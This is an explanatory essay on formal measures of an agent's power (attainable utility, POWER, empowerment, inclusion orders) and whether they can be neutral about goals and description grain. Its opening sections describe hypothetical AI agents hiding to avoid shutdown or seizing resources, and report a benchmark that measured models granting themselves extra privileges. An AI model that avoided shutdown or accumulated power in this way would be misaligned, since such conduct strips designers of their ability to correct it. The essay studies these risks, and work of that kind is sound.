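# Can a measure of an agent's power over its options be neutral about which goals or dimensions count?

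## What does it mean to measure power by an agent's options?

In research on AI safety, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program that books flights. On one common account, an agent's power is its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whatever its actual goals are. Money is power in this sense because it helps with most goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because restraint gets in the way of nearly all of them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives both examples and turns the account into a formula. Other researchers have written rival formulas. All of them start from the agent's options, meaning everything it could bring about from its current situation, and yield a number or a ranking.

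### Why limit an agent's power?

Designers tell a learning agent what to do by writing a reward function, a rule that scores situations, and such rules are easy to get wrong. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes the design process as a game of many rounds, in which the designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct the mistakes they see. The game goes badly if the agent does something irreversible in an early round. For example, a factory robot with a mistake in its reward function might break expensive equipment, and correcting the function would not repair the equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue many different goals. Broken equipment hampers every goal that needs it, and the correct goal, which the designers have not yet specified, may well be one of them.

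That is an argument against losing options. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's method also penalises gaining them, because an agent can gain options by avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent foresees that it will be shut down if it does nothing. If it hides somewhere in the factory, it will be able to do far more than it could when switched off, so its options have grown compared with inaction. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, and the designers would lose their means of correcting the agent.

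The worry about gains extends well beyond off switches. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means serve almost any end, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and gathering information. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) retells Marvin Minsky's story of an AI that sets out to prove a mathematical conjecture and, without any ill will, turns the whole planet into computing machinery to raise its chance of success. Turner asks whether designers could build capable agents that have limited impact and do not seek power "absent a full solution" to the problem of giving AI the right goals. A penalty on power is attractive mainly because nobody can yet fully state human values, and a measure of options looks much easier to specify.

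A measure of power would also help track how much power people keep as they hand more decisions to machines. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) want a measure for this purpose and for recognising an AI that is amassing power.

Researchers disagree about how much there is to fear from power-seeking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it hard enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would serve many of his own goals but says he would not rob a bank to get it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but thinks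 it may predict little, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its goals.

Tests on current systems have found little power-seeking in at least one ordinary setting. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven frontier models administer a Linux machine, over 2,800 tasks in all, and looked for actions such as granting themselves extra privileges. After correcting for the bias of the automated judges, they estimated rates of power-seeking from 0 to about 5 percent per model. This is reassuring about those models in that job, but it does less to weaken the case for a safeguard, which is meant to hold when a system turns out worse than expected. Tarsney remarks that even odds of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. To measure power, Azarm and colleagues set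 a baseline of what each task required and counted whatever went beyond it, though they concede that the judges faced the same ambiguity as the models about what a task requires. Researchers can draw up such a baseline for a task like creating a user account, but a general penalty would have to work where nobody has drawn one up.

### One key, two doors

Suppose a robot has one chance to unlock one of two rooms. In the paint room, it can make a crate red, green or blue. In the alarm room, it can leave a fire alarm on or off. If it waits, it loses the chance and everything stays as it is. This makes six outcomes, counting waiting as different from opening the alarm room and leaving the alarm alone. A second description of the same building has only four outcomes, because it merges the three colours into "crate painted". If we measure power by counting the outcomes the robot can reach after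 opening a door, the paint room gives it more power under the first description (three outcomes against two), and the alarm room gives it more under the second (two against one).

Most of the vocabulary for such questions comes from the Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard model of choice over time. The robot and its building make up a small one, with these parts:

- A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as "robot in the corridor, key in hand, crate bare".
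- An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as opening the paint room. For each state and action the model gives the probability of every possible next state: a sticky lock might open nine times in ten.
- A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "open the paint room, then paint the crate red".
- A reward is the number the agent collects in a state, say 1 for every minute that the crate is red. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now.

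"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

An agent's option set is the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from its current position. In the paint room, the robot's option set includes "red for certain" and "red or green on a coin toss". If the robot can randomise freely, the set contains every mixture of the three colours. In the alarm room it contains every mixture of "on" and "off", and after waiting it contains a single outcome, which is certain.

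Tarsney calls these distributions lotteries. His agents move through a finite decision tree and care only about where they end up. The agents that Turner, Smith and colleagues study never reach an end, so instead of final outcomes, the option set records how often each policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. If the discount factor γ is ½, each time step counts half as much as the one before. A robot that stays in one room forever then makes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to it, while a robot that alternates between two rooms makes 4/3 discounted visits to the first and 2/3 to the second. A policy's value is the sum over all states of its discounted visits to each state times the reward there.

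Attainable utility is the most expected value an agent could achieve for a given goal from a given state. Suppose a traveller has a 60 percent chance of catching her flight by bus and a 90 percent chance by taxi. Her attainable utility for the goal of catching it is 0.9, and if the taxi drivers go on strike it falls to 0.6. In symbols, with L for the option set and u for the goal, it is

max over l in L of u(l),

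where u(l) is the expected score of the lottery l. The formula needs both ingredients. Two agents with the same option set have the same attainable utility for every goal, but the option set does not pick out a goal.

Measuring power by what an agent "could achieve" includes goals the agent doesn't know how to reach. For example, some policy has the buyer of a lottery ticket choose the winning number, but Turner, Smith and colleagues observe that it seems wrong to say the buyer has the power to win. They therefore also define a version of the measure that counts only the best policy the agent knows about for each goal.

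In information theory, a channel is anything that carries a signal from an input to an output. Its capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the output can carry about the input when inputs are chosen in the best possible way. A switch that reliably turns a lamp on or off has a capacity of one bit, and a dial that reliably sets one of four brightnesses has two. If the wire is cut, the capacity is zero because the switch no longer affects the lamp. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) describes a channel for an agent, in which the input is a sequence of actions and the output is the resulting state.

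These two ideas lead to two families of measure. The attainable-utility family, which includes the average that Turner, Smith and colleagues call POWER, scores a position by how well the agent could do at each of a set of goals, so someone has to choose the goals and their weights. The empowerment family scores a position by the channel capacity from the agent's actions to some future variable. Its formula contains no goals, but someone still has to choose the variable. Engineers call this variable the sensor, and in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) it determines which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

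### Three things "neutral" can mean

Turner once hoped that a measure of an agent's impact might become the first safeguard to stop a powerful agent with a flawed goal "without assuming anything about the objective". *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* quotes this remark and is "quite skeptical" of it. Whether such a measure can be neutral depends largely on what it is meant to be neutral about, because the word "neutral" covers at least three different properties.

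The easiest kind of neutrality to obtain is label neutrality, which means that swapping the names of outcomes or goals doesn't change the measure. A room where the robot can only paint the crate red then scores the same as a room where it can only switch the alarm off. Tarsney defends this by arguing that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to expect it to prefer red to green, so to them any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values shuffled among the outcomes. Heitzig and Potham list neutrality to goal labels among the axioms of their measure of human power, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use.

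Description neutrality further requires that the measure's ranking not change when the same world is described with finer or coarser distinctions between outcomes, or in different units. Units are a problem because a goal scored in pence gives a hundred times the attainable utility of the same goal scored in pounds, although the best course of action is identical. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues address this by dividing their penalty by a scaling term.

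Grain, or how finely outcomes are divided into states, is harder to deal with, as an example from Thorstad shows. In the small environment that Turner, Smith and colleagues use, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, and under most ways of shuffling rewards among the states, an agent does better to go elsewhere. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that under most shufflings an agent does better to enter it than to go to the other two rooms. Thorstad takes this to pose a dilemma. If most agents really would go to Dreamland, engineers could make them safe by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number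 of states was never good evidence about shutdown. A defender could reply that Dreamland is a new environment rather than a finer description of the old one, since an agent might care which sheep it counts. But deciding whether those differences are real requires choosing a grain. The theorem treats labels even-handedly in both environments, and its result reverses because many states have replaced one.

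A value-neutral measure includes no judgement about which outcomes matter. Victoria Krakovna, who works on measures of side effects, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is "probably not possible to construct an impact measure that's value agnostic" and also useful. She and her interviewer, Daniel Filan, were discussing changes to the weather. A change in the weather a year from now probably should not count as a side effect, even though it makes the world very different in some sense, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city should. Filan asked what separates the two cases, other than people caring more about one of them.

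People often confuse arguments for one of these properties with arguments for another. Tarsney's appeal to ignorance starts from a list of outcomes and shows that no item on it deserves special treatment. It applies equally well to the six-outcome and four-outcome descriptions of the robot's building, so it gives no reason to choose one list over the other. Similarly, a formula without goals can't favour any goal, but it still has a sensor, which may or may not register the crate's colour.

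Label neutrality is also not the same as value neutrality. Treating "crate red" and "alarm off" alike is reasonable when predicting the behaviour of an unknown agent, and Tarsney wants the measure for prediction. If the measure were instead used to penalise an agent for having power, control over a crate's colour would count as much as control over whether anybody hears about a fire, which the people who work in the building might not consider neutral.

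## Can two option sets be compared without choosing any goals?

One way to avoid choosing goals is to say that a position gives an agent at least as much power as another if every possible goal has at least as high an attainable utility there. This avoids weighing goals against each other, because a single goal with lower attainable utility is enough to rule out the ranking. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, applies the same idea to a person who must choose between menus before she knows her own preferences. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if she would do at least as well from it whatever her preferences are. If she could have any logically possible preferences, the first menu meets this condition exactly when it contains every option in the second. Foster calls the result "the most incomplete quasiordering consistent with monotonicity", meaning that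 of all the rankings that never count an extra option as a loss, it leaves the most pairs unranked.

### Why unanimity comes down to inclusion

The same result holds for option sets made up of lotteries. The easy half of the argument is that if option set A contains option set B, an agent with A can choose anything an agent with B could, so A is at least as good as B for every goal.

For the other half, suppose that B contains a lottery that A lacks. We need a goal that does better with B. Border (2016) proves in *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* that, given a closed convex set and a point outside it, some linear function scores the point higher than everything in the set, by a definite margin. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its own boundary. A lottery is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes.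 A linear function multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Expected utility is calculated the same way, so we can read the weights as a goal.

For example, suppose the robot can make the crate red with probability at most 1/2 with A, and B includes a lottery in which red has probability 3/5. If the goal values red at 1 and everything else at 0, the robot can get an expected value of at least 3/5 with B but at most 1/2 with A. Whenever B has a lottery that A lacks, B is better than A for some goal, so A is at least as good as B for every goal only if A contains all of B.

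The argument requires convex option sets, so agents must be able to randomise freely. Suppose one robot can only paint the crate red or green, while another can also toss a coin to choose the colour. Both robots can achieve any goal equally well, because the coin toss's expected score is the average of the two colours' scores, which can't exceed the better one. The first robot's option set is smaller, but the unanimity test treats the two sets as equal.

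The inclusion order ranks one position above another only if its option set contains the other's. It ranks none of the choices facing the robot with the key, because under the six-outcome description no two of the option sets share a lottery. The paint room is best if the only goal is to get red, the alarm room is best if the only goal is a working alarm, and waiting is best if the goal is to leave both doors shut. We could get a ranking by excluding some of these goals, for instance by admitting only goals that put one of the alarm outcomes above every colour, but that would be a judgement about which outcomes matter.

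### What would a random agent choose?

To predict what an agent with unknown goals will do, Tarsney imagines a random agent, whose utilities for the outcomes come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is label-neutral, so swapping outcomes leaves it unchanged. Every region of possible utilities has nonzero probability. And the agent has zero probability of valuing all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goals. A result about random agents has to hold for every distribution that meets these conditions. If two positions are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

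He then defines four ways one position can be more powerful than another and works out how reliably a random agent would choose the more powerful one.

| Relation | When one position ranks strictly above another | How often a random agent chooses the higher position | Ranking of the robot's choices (six outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Its option set contains the other's, and more | More often than the lower one | None |
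| Interiority | The other's option set lies inside its own, with room to spare in every direction | Always | None |
| Permuted inclusion | Its option set contains the other's, and more, once we rename outcomes | At least as often as the lower one | Paint, then alarm, then waiting |
| Permuted interiority | The other's option set lies inside its own, with room to spare in every direction, once we rename outcomes | More often than the lower one | None |

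The result for inclusion follows from the separating goal. An agent never does worse with the larger option set, so it chooses the smaller one only when the two tie, and then only half the time. Some agents strictly prefer the larger set. In the example above, an agent with the goal of painting the crate red did better with the larger set by at least 1/10, and any agent whose goal differs from that one by less than 1/20 on each outcome still does better with it. These goals fill a region, so they have nonzero probability.

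Under interiority, the agent can improve on its best lottery from the smaller set. It can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and the new lottery still lies within the larger set. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might expand an agent's options in this way.

Permuted inclusion lets us compare positions that lead to quite different outcomes. Turner and colleagues used a similar idea earlier. As Thorstad explains, they treat one state as offering at least as many options as a second if the first state's option set "contains a copy" of the second's, meaning that the second set fits inside the first after we swap some pairs of states. They prove that the first state then has at least as much average attainable utility as the second under most reshufflings of the rewards.

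If we rename "alarm on" as "red" and "alarm off" as "green", the alarm room's option set fits inside the paint room's. Waiting leads to one certain outcome, which we can rename to fit inside either set. So permuted inclusion ranks paint above alarm and alarm above waiting. When no two outcomes tie for best, a random agent is equally likely to prefer any of the six, so it opens the paint room with probability 1/2, opens the alarm room with probability 1/3 and waits with probability 1/6.

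Merging the three colours changes the probabilities to 1/4 for paint, 1/2 for alarm and 1/4 for waiting. Alarm now ranks above paint, as merging also did when we counted outcomes, and paint now ties with waiting. So permuted inclusion has label neutrality but not description neutrality.

Even when permuted inclusion ranks one position strictly higher, a random agent may be no more likely to choose it. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up becomes the first of the two available from going down, so going down ranks strictly higher. But the second lottery helps only agents who would have gone down for the first. An agent therefore goes up if it prefers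 outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and each preference is equally likely.

Permuted interiority rules out such cases. Call the smaller option set S, its renamed copy S′ and the larger set L, and suppose that S′ lies well inside L. A random agent is as likely to prefer S to S′ as the reverse. Agents who prefer S′ also prefer L to S, because L improves on S′. Some agents who only just prefer S to S′ also prefer L to S, so a random agent is more likely to prefer L to S than the reverse. This guarantee is stronger, but the relation ranks fewer pairs. It ranks none of the robot's choices, for example, because each of the robot's option sets includes an outcome that is certain. Such an outcome is a corner of the space of lotteries, and renaming turns corners into corners, which never lie well inside any option set.

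Thorstad objects that renaming shows little about how real agents behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he assigns to the two outcomes, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. He could also blackmail or murder her, and adding these outcomes makes most reshufflings of his values favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. The objection seems right for agents whose training or upbringing shapes their values, and Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of future AI systems will be anything like random. The inclusion order avoids this problem because an agent with the larger option set does at least as well by its actual goals, wherever they came from.

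### Veto or boost

Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions if random agents must always be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower. His proof covers three or more outcomes, and the case of three is enough to show how it works.

A machine is about to paint a crate red, green or blue, and the robot can choose one of two controls. The veto lets it rule out one colour, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. The boost lets it raise one colour's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

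In one population, the agents are easy to please. Each values two colours at 1 and the third at 0, and the disliked colour is equally likely to be any of the three. With the veto, an agent rules out the colour it dislikes and gets 1. With the boost it gets 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it chooses the veto. In a second population, the agents are hard to please. Each values one colour at 1 and the other two at 0. An agent gets 1/2 with the veto and 3/5 with the boost, so it chooses the boost.

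Both populations treat the colours alike. Neither assigns positive probability to every region of possible utilities, but adding a few agents with other goals fixes this and hardly changes the proportions. A complete ranking must rank the veto at least as high as the boost, or the boost at least as high as the veto. Either way, nearly all the agents in one of the populations will choose the other control.

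The disagreement also arises in less extreme populations. If an agent values its favourite colour at 1, its least favourite at 0 and the remaining one at x, the veto is worth (1 + x)/2 and the boost is worth 3/5 + x/5. The agent therefore prefers the veto if x is above 1/3 and the boost if x is below it. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, two thirds of agents choose the veto. Cubing all those utilities, which makes agents harder to please, lowers the share to about 43 percent.

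A numerical score doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney considers averaging the highest probability that an agent can give to each possible event, counting every event equally. This score ranks the veto first, which is the wrong ranking for hard-to-please agents. They would be unhappy with most outcomes, so they want to make the few good ones more likely, whereas agents who would be happy with most outcomes want protection against the few bad ones.

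More assumptions would allow more comparisons. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also studies agents with random desires, but he assumes that an agent is as likely to value an outcome by some amount above the average as by the same amount below it, and that its desires for different outcomes are independent. This makes any goal as likely as its reverse, and reversing a goal changes x into 1 − x. So x is as likely to be below 1/3 as above 2/3, and agents therefore choose the veto at least half the time. These assumptions seem about as harmless as Tarsney's, but they decide the comparison by ruling out a population in which most agents are hard to please.

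### Changing the grain

Inclusion is much more robust to a change of description than permuted inclusion is. To make a description coarser, we merge outcomes and add up their probabilities. If A contains every lottery in B, it still does after merging. But a strict inclusion may become a tie. For example, a robot that can paint the crate red or green has a larger option set than one that can only paint it red, but the two sets are the same once we merge the colours.

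A finer description can't reverse a strict ranking either. Suppose A strictly contains B under the coarse description, but B contains A under some finer one. Merging the outcomes again would make B contain A under the coarse description too, which contradicts the assumption that A strictly contains B.

A finer description can remove a ranking, though. Suppose we treat waiting as the same outcome as opening the alarm room but leaving the alarm alone, because we see no important difference between them. The alarm room's option set then contains the option set from waiting, so the inclusion order ranks the alarm room higher. If we count the open door as a difference, the two option sets no longer overlap and the ranking disappears.

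Gallow calls a decision "grand world" if no outcome could follow from two different acts, for instance because every outcome records what the agent chose. The option sets that follow from different acts then never overlap, so the inclusion order can't rank any of the agent's immediate choices. He thinks this is the right way to describe real decisions. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than take a break to turn humanity into raw materials, and if we leave the break out of the description, we assume the agent has no such preference. The level of detail in the outcomes therefore never reverses the inclusion order, but it determines how much the order can rank, and the order can rank very little at the level Gallow favors.

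### Is it trivial that power is useful?

Gallow argues that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without drawbacks, then it is useful by definition. Birthday candles are useful in the same sense if they have no drawbacks, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will carry them. If power instead means having more options, Gallow is less sure that it is always useful, because choosing among more options takes more thought and having them may make other people resentful.

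The inclusion order ranks the longer menu above the shorter one only if we leave thinking time and resentment out of the outcomes. If we count them, the longer menu doesn't offer everything that the shorter one does.

Tarsney concedes that his proofs about inclusion and interiority are elementary, and points out that Gallow's tautology concerns power relative to an agent's own ends. One of his two replies is that the results also bear on what an agent would risk for more power. Suppose the painting machine picks a colour at random, with probability 1/3 for each. The robot can try to take full control of the machine, but with probability p the attempt fails and it gets its least favourite colour. For a hard-to-please agent, leaving the machine alone is worth 1/3 and the attempt is worth 1 − p, so it will try if p is below 2/3. An easy-to-please agent already expects 2/3, so it will accept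 a risk of up to 1/3. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the colours will accept some risk to control the machine, but not every agent would do so for birthday candles.

The other reply is that inclusion covers several of the means that people usually list as useful for most goals. Free information never shrinks an option set, because an agent can look and then act as if it hadn't. Similarly, survival gives an agent at least as many options as destruction if the agent could do nothing and so produce the same lottery over outcomes as its destruction would. Tarsney says these arguments take a little idealisation. For survival, the idealisation is a choice of grain, since it treats a world with an idle agent as the same outcome as a world with no agent. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to kill itself, and for that agent the two outcomes are very different.

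Gallow finds that random agents lean towards acts that leave more choices for later, but he denies that this amounts to seeking power. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things equal, a random agent that commits to a plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing. Few people would describe this as a strategy for gaining power. The example counts against using the number of future choices as a measure of power. It does not count against the inclusion order, which doesn't rank the two acts if being safe from the start differs from reaching safety after playing.

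### Near-absolute power

An agent has absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. If it can also randomise, its option set contains every lottery, and hence every other option set. The inclusion order therefore ranks absolute power above every position that offers less. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents rank the veto and the boost differently, but full control of the painting machine is at least as good as either option for both kinds of agent.

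No real agent is likely to have absolute power, so the result needs to hold approximately for near-absolute power too. Tarsney argues that it does, because a small change in an agent's option set makes only a small difference to its attainable utility. Suppose the robot can get any colour it likes with probability 0.98, with the remaining 0.02 split evenly between the other two. A hard-to-please agent gets 0.98, against 1/2 with the veto. An easy-to-please agent gets 0.99, against 1 with the veto, so it still prefers the veto, and the inclusion order doesn't rank the two positions. But easy-to-please agents lose only 0.01 by having near-absolute power instead of the veto, while hard-to-please agents gain 0.48. Because near-absolute power can't leave any agent much worse off, Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects without it or would have to give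 up a great deal to get it.

How near an agent can come to absolute power also depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we divide them finely enough. If outcomes include the agent's own history, an agent that has fought for power can no longer bring about a world in which it never sought power. He thinks his results will be more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and pursuing power usually means giving something up.

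One person can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that they would go along with any toppings one of them suggested. They all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's control limits another's, but we would have to compare both people's option sets to see this.

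## How much does average attainable utility depend on which goals are averaged?

The inclusion order leaves most pairs of positions unranked because doing worse on a single goal can keep one position from ranking above another. If we instead average an agent's attainable utility over many goals, we can compare any two positions, because doing well on some goals can make up for doing badly on another. But we then have to decide how much weight each goal gets. These weights form the goal distribution, a probability distribution over reward functions.

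### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER, their version of this average, to empowerment for agents in a Markov decision process. For a state s and a discount factor γ, it is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from the goal distribution, V*(s, γ) is the agent's attainable utility for R starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by the goal distribution.

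The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next, so it doesn't reflect the agent's control over the future. An agent's discounted visits add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and attainable utility usually grows with it. The factor in front corrects for this. The visits from the next step onwards add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards, with the agent following the best policy for each goal, and it lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does.

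In the small environment that Turner and colleagues use, an agent can shut down for good or enter a room on the left or right. Suppose that the reward for each state is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. In the right room, the agent can settle in whichever of two states it prefers, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The left room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them. It can visit the other but must then return. From the state where it can stay, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ is 1/2 and 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

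These numbers match intuition, but they depend on the draws being independent and uniform. Turner and colleagues write that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution". For example, if the goal distribution contains only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER.

### Three draws or one

We can calculate the same average for the robot with one key and two doors. Suppose its choice of outcome takes effect at the next step and is permanent. The POWER of being in a room is then the average reward of the best outcome available there. With n independent uniform draws, the chance that all of them fall below x is xⁿ, so the best draw averages n/(n + 1). The paint room, with three colours, has a POWER of 3/4, the alarm room 2/3, and waiting 1/2.

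If we merge the three colours into "crate painted", the paint room has one outcome and its score drops to 1/2. The alarm room now ranks first, and the paint room ties with waiting.

The robot can do the same things as before, but the goals are different. Under the six-outcome description, a separate utility is drawn for each colour, so the robot has three chances of finding a colour that its goal rates highly, whereas under the four-outcome description all the colours share one draw. We can see the difference by translating each goal distribution into the other description.

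We translate the four-outcome distribution by giving red, green and blue the same reward in every goal. The paint room then scores 1/2, even though the description lists three colours. We translate the six-outcome distribution by giving "crate painted" the best of three draws, because the robot will pick whichever colour suits its goal best. The paint room then scores 3/4, even though the description lists only one outcome there.

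| Description | Goal distribution | Paint | Alarm | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes | Independent and uniform | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Four outcomes | The same goals, translated | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Four outcomes | Independent and uniform | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Six outcomes | The same goals, translated | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

So if we settle on the goals first, the grain of the description doesn't affect the scores. But "independent and uniform" describes a different distribution over goals at each grain. Neither distribution looks neutral when translated to the other grain, because one ties the three colours' values together and the other favours painted crates over everything else. The translation also depends on what the robot controls. If a machine picked the colour at random, "crate painted" would be worth the average of the three colours' values rather than the highest.

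The two uniform distributions make opposite extreme assumptions about how many goals distinguish between the colours. Suppose a fraction q of goals assign each colour a separately drawn utility and the rest rate all colours alike. The paint room's average attainable utility is then 1/2 + q/4, which exceeds the alarm room's only if q is above 2/3. The six-outcome description sets q to 1 and the four-outcome description sets it to 0, but nothing about the building supports either value.

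Choosing a grain and treating all labels alike doesn't settle every comparison, as we would expect from Tarsney's impossibility result. In the robot's choice between the veto and the boost, the veto has the higher average, 0.625 to 0.6, when rewards are independent and uniform. If we raise every reward to the fourth power, the boost has the higher average, 0.291 to 0.286. If we cube the rewards instead, both options average exactly 0.35, although most agents do better with the boost.

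That tie shows that an average can hide what is best for most goals. Turner and colleagues give a starker example. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is the best choice with probability 2/3, because reaching the higher-POWER state is a detour for most goals.

### Most permutations of every goal

To avoid relying on a single distribution, Turner and colleagues start from any goal distribution, even one that contains only one reward function, and consider every distribution they can get by reshuffling which state gets which reward. They call this collection an orbit. To compare two states, they count how many distributions in the orbit give each state more POWER than the other.

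One reward function gives 1 for leaving the alarm on and 0 for the robot's other five outcomes. Its orbit has six members, one for each outcome that could receive the 1. The paint room scores higher than the alarm room under three members, lower under two, and the same under the one that rewards waiting.

Whichever reward function we start from, the paint room gets at least as many votes as the alarm room. Suppose a reward function favours the alarm room. We swap the rewards for "alarm on" and "red", and also those for "alarm off" and "green". The paint room now offers both of the rewards that the alarm room used to offer, as well as the reward for blue, so the new reward function favours the paint room. Making the same swaps again restores the original function, so each vote for the alarm room is paired with a different vote for the paint room.

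This improves on a single average because the result holds for every reward function, including one the designers have already written down. It also removes one problem with units, because changing a goal's units changes its weight in an average but not in a count of goals.

However, we can only permute a reward function over a list of states, and the result depends on that list. If we merge the colours into one state, the orbit of the same reward function has four members. Two favour the alarm room, one favours the paint room and one favours neither, so the alarm room now comes out ahead. The swapping argument also now favours the alarm room, because the paint room's single outcome can be matched to one of the alarm room's two. Even considering every permutation of every goal therefore depends on an earlier choice of what to count as a separate state. The original list counted red and green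 as two states, but all the ways of leaving an alarm off as one.

Turner and colleagues point out that "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. To read "most" as "probably", we again need a weighting.

Different comparisons may also have majorities made up of different goals. If the robot's six outcomes all have different rewards, paint ranks above alarm in 60 percent of reshufflings of those rewards, alarm ranks above waiting in 67 percent, and paint ranks above waiting in 75 percent. Only a third of the reshufflings produce the full order of paint, alarm, waiting.

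Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show how large the majority must be for a much wider class of agents. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if permuting its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that favours set A has n permuted versions that favour set B, and no two settings share a version, then settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1.

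They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death is best in two of them, and one of the fruits is best in the other four.

For the robot, we can swap the reward for waiting with the reward for any of the three colours. This gives n = 3, so among the permutations that favour either waiting or the paint room, at least n/(n + 1), or three quarters, favour the paint room. If we merge the colours, n falls to 1 and the guaranteed share falls to a half. If we distinguish 99 shades of paint, it rises to 99 percent. Independent uniform rewards gave us the same fraction, so both results depend on how finely we distinguish the colours.

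The result also holds for agents that don't choose optimally, such as one that picks an ending at random or one that learns by trying different actions and settling on whichever seems to give the most reward. It doesn't hold for an agent that does the same thing regardless of its settings.

### Goals about features and goals about histories

Designers usually reward a few features of the situation, such as points scored or rooms cleaned, rather than setting a separate reward for every state. This rules out most reshufflings. Turner and Tadepalli study the effect in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps.

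They first let the reward depend on exactly what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, because the score, the items held and the room can all vary. They set n to the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Because n is large, nearly all reshufflings favour leaving.

Turner and Tadepalli then consider a reward that adds up fixed amounts for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. A player that stays in the first room can finish with one key or nothing, while one that can explore three more rooms can also get a sword. Their argument now relies on swapping the value of a key with the value of a sword, which guarantees only that at least half of the permutations favour leaving. The game is the same, but most differences between screens no longer affect the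 reward.

Defining goals over features can also remove the guarantee. Suppose the robot's goal is a weighted sum of the litres of paint and the number of batteries it holds, and it can either fill its store or throw everything away. If the weights are −1 and −2, the robot prefers to throw everything away, and swapping the weights, which is the only other permutation, doesn't change that. We could get a majority for filling the store by assuming that positive weights are more plausible, but that assumption about goals doesn't follow from symmetry.

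In other cases, features make the majority larger. If goals distinguished the crate's colours but treated "alarm on" and "alarm off" alike, the share of goals guaranteed to favour the paint room over the alarm room would rise from a half to three quarters.

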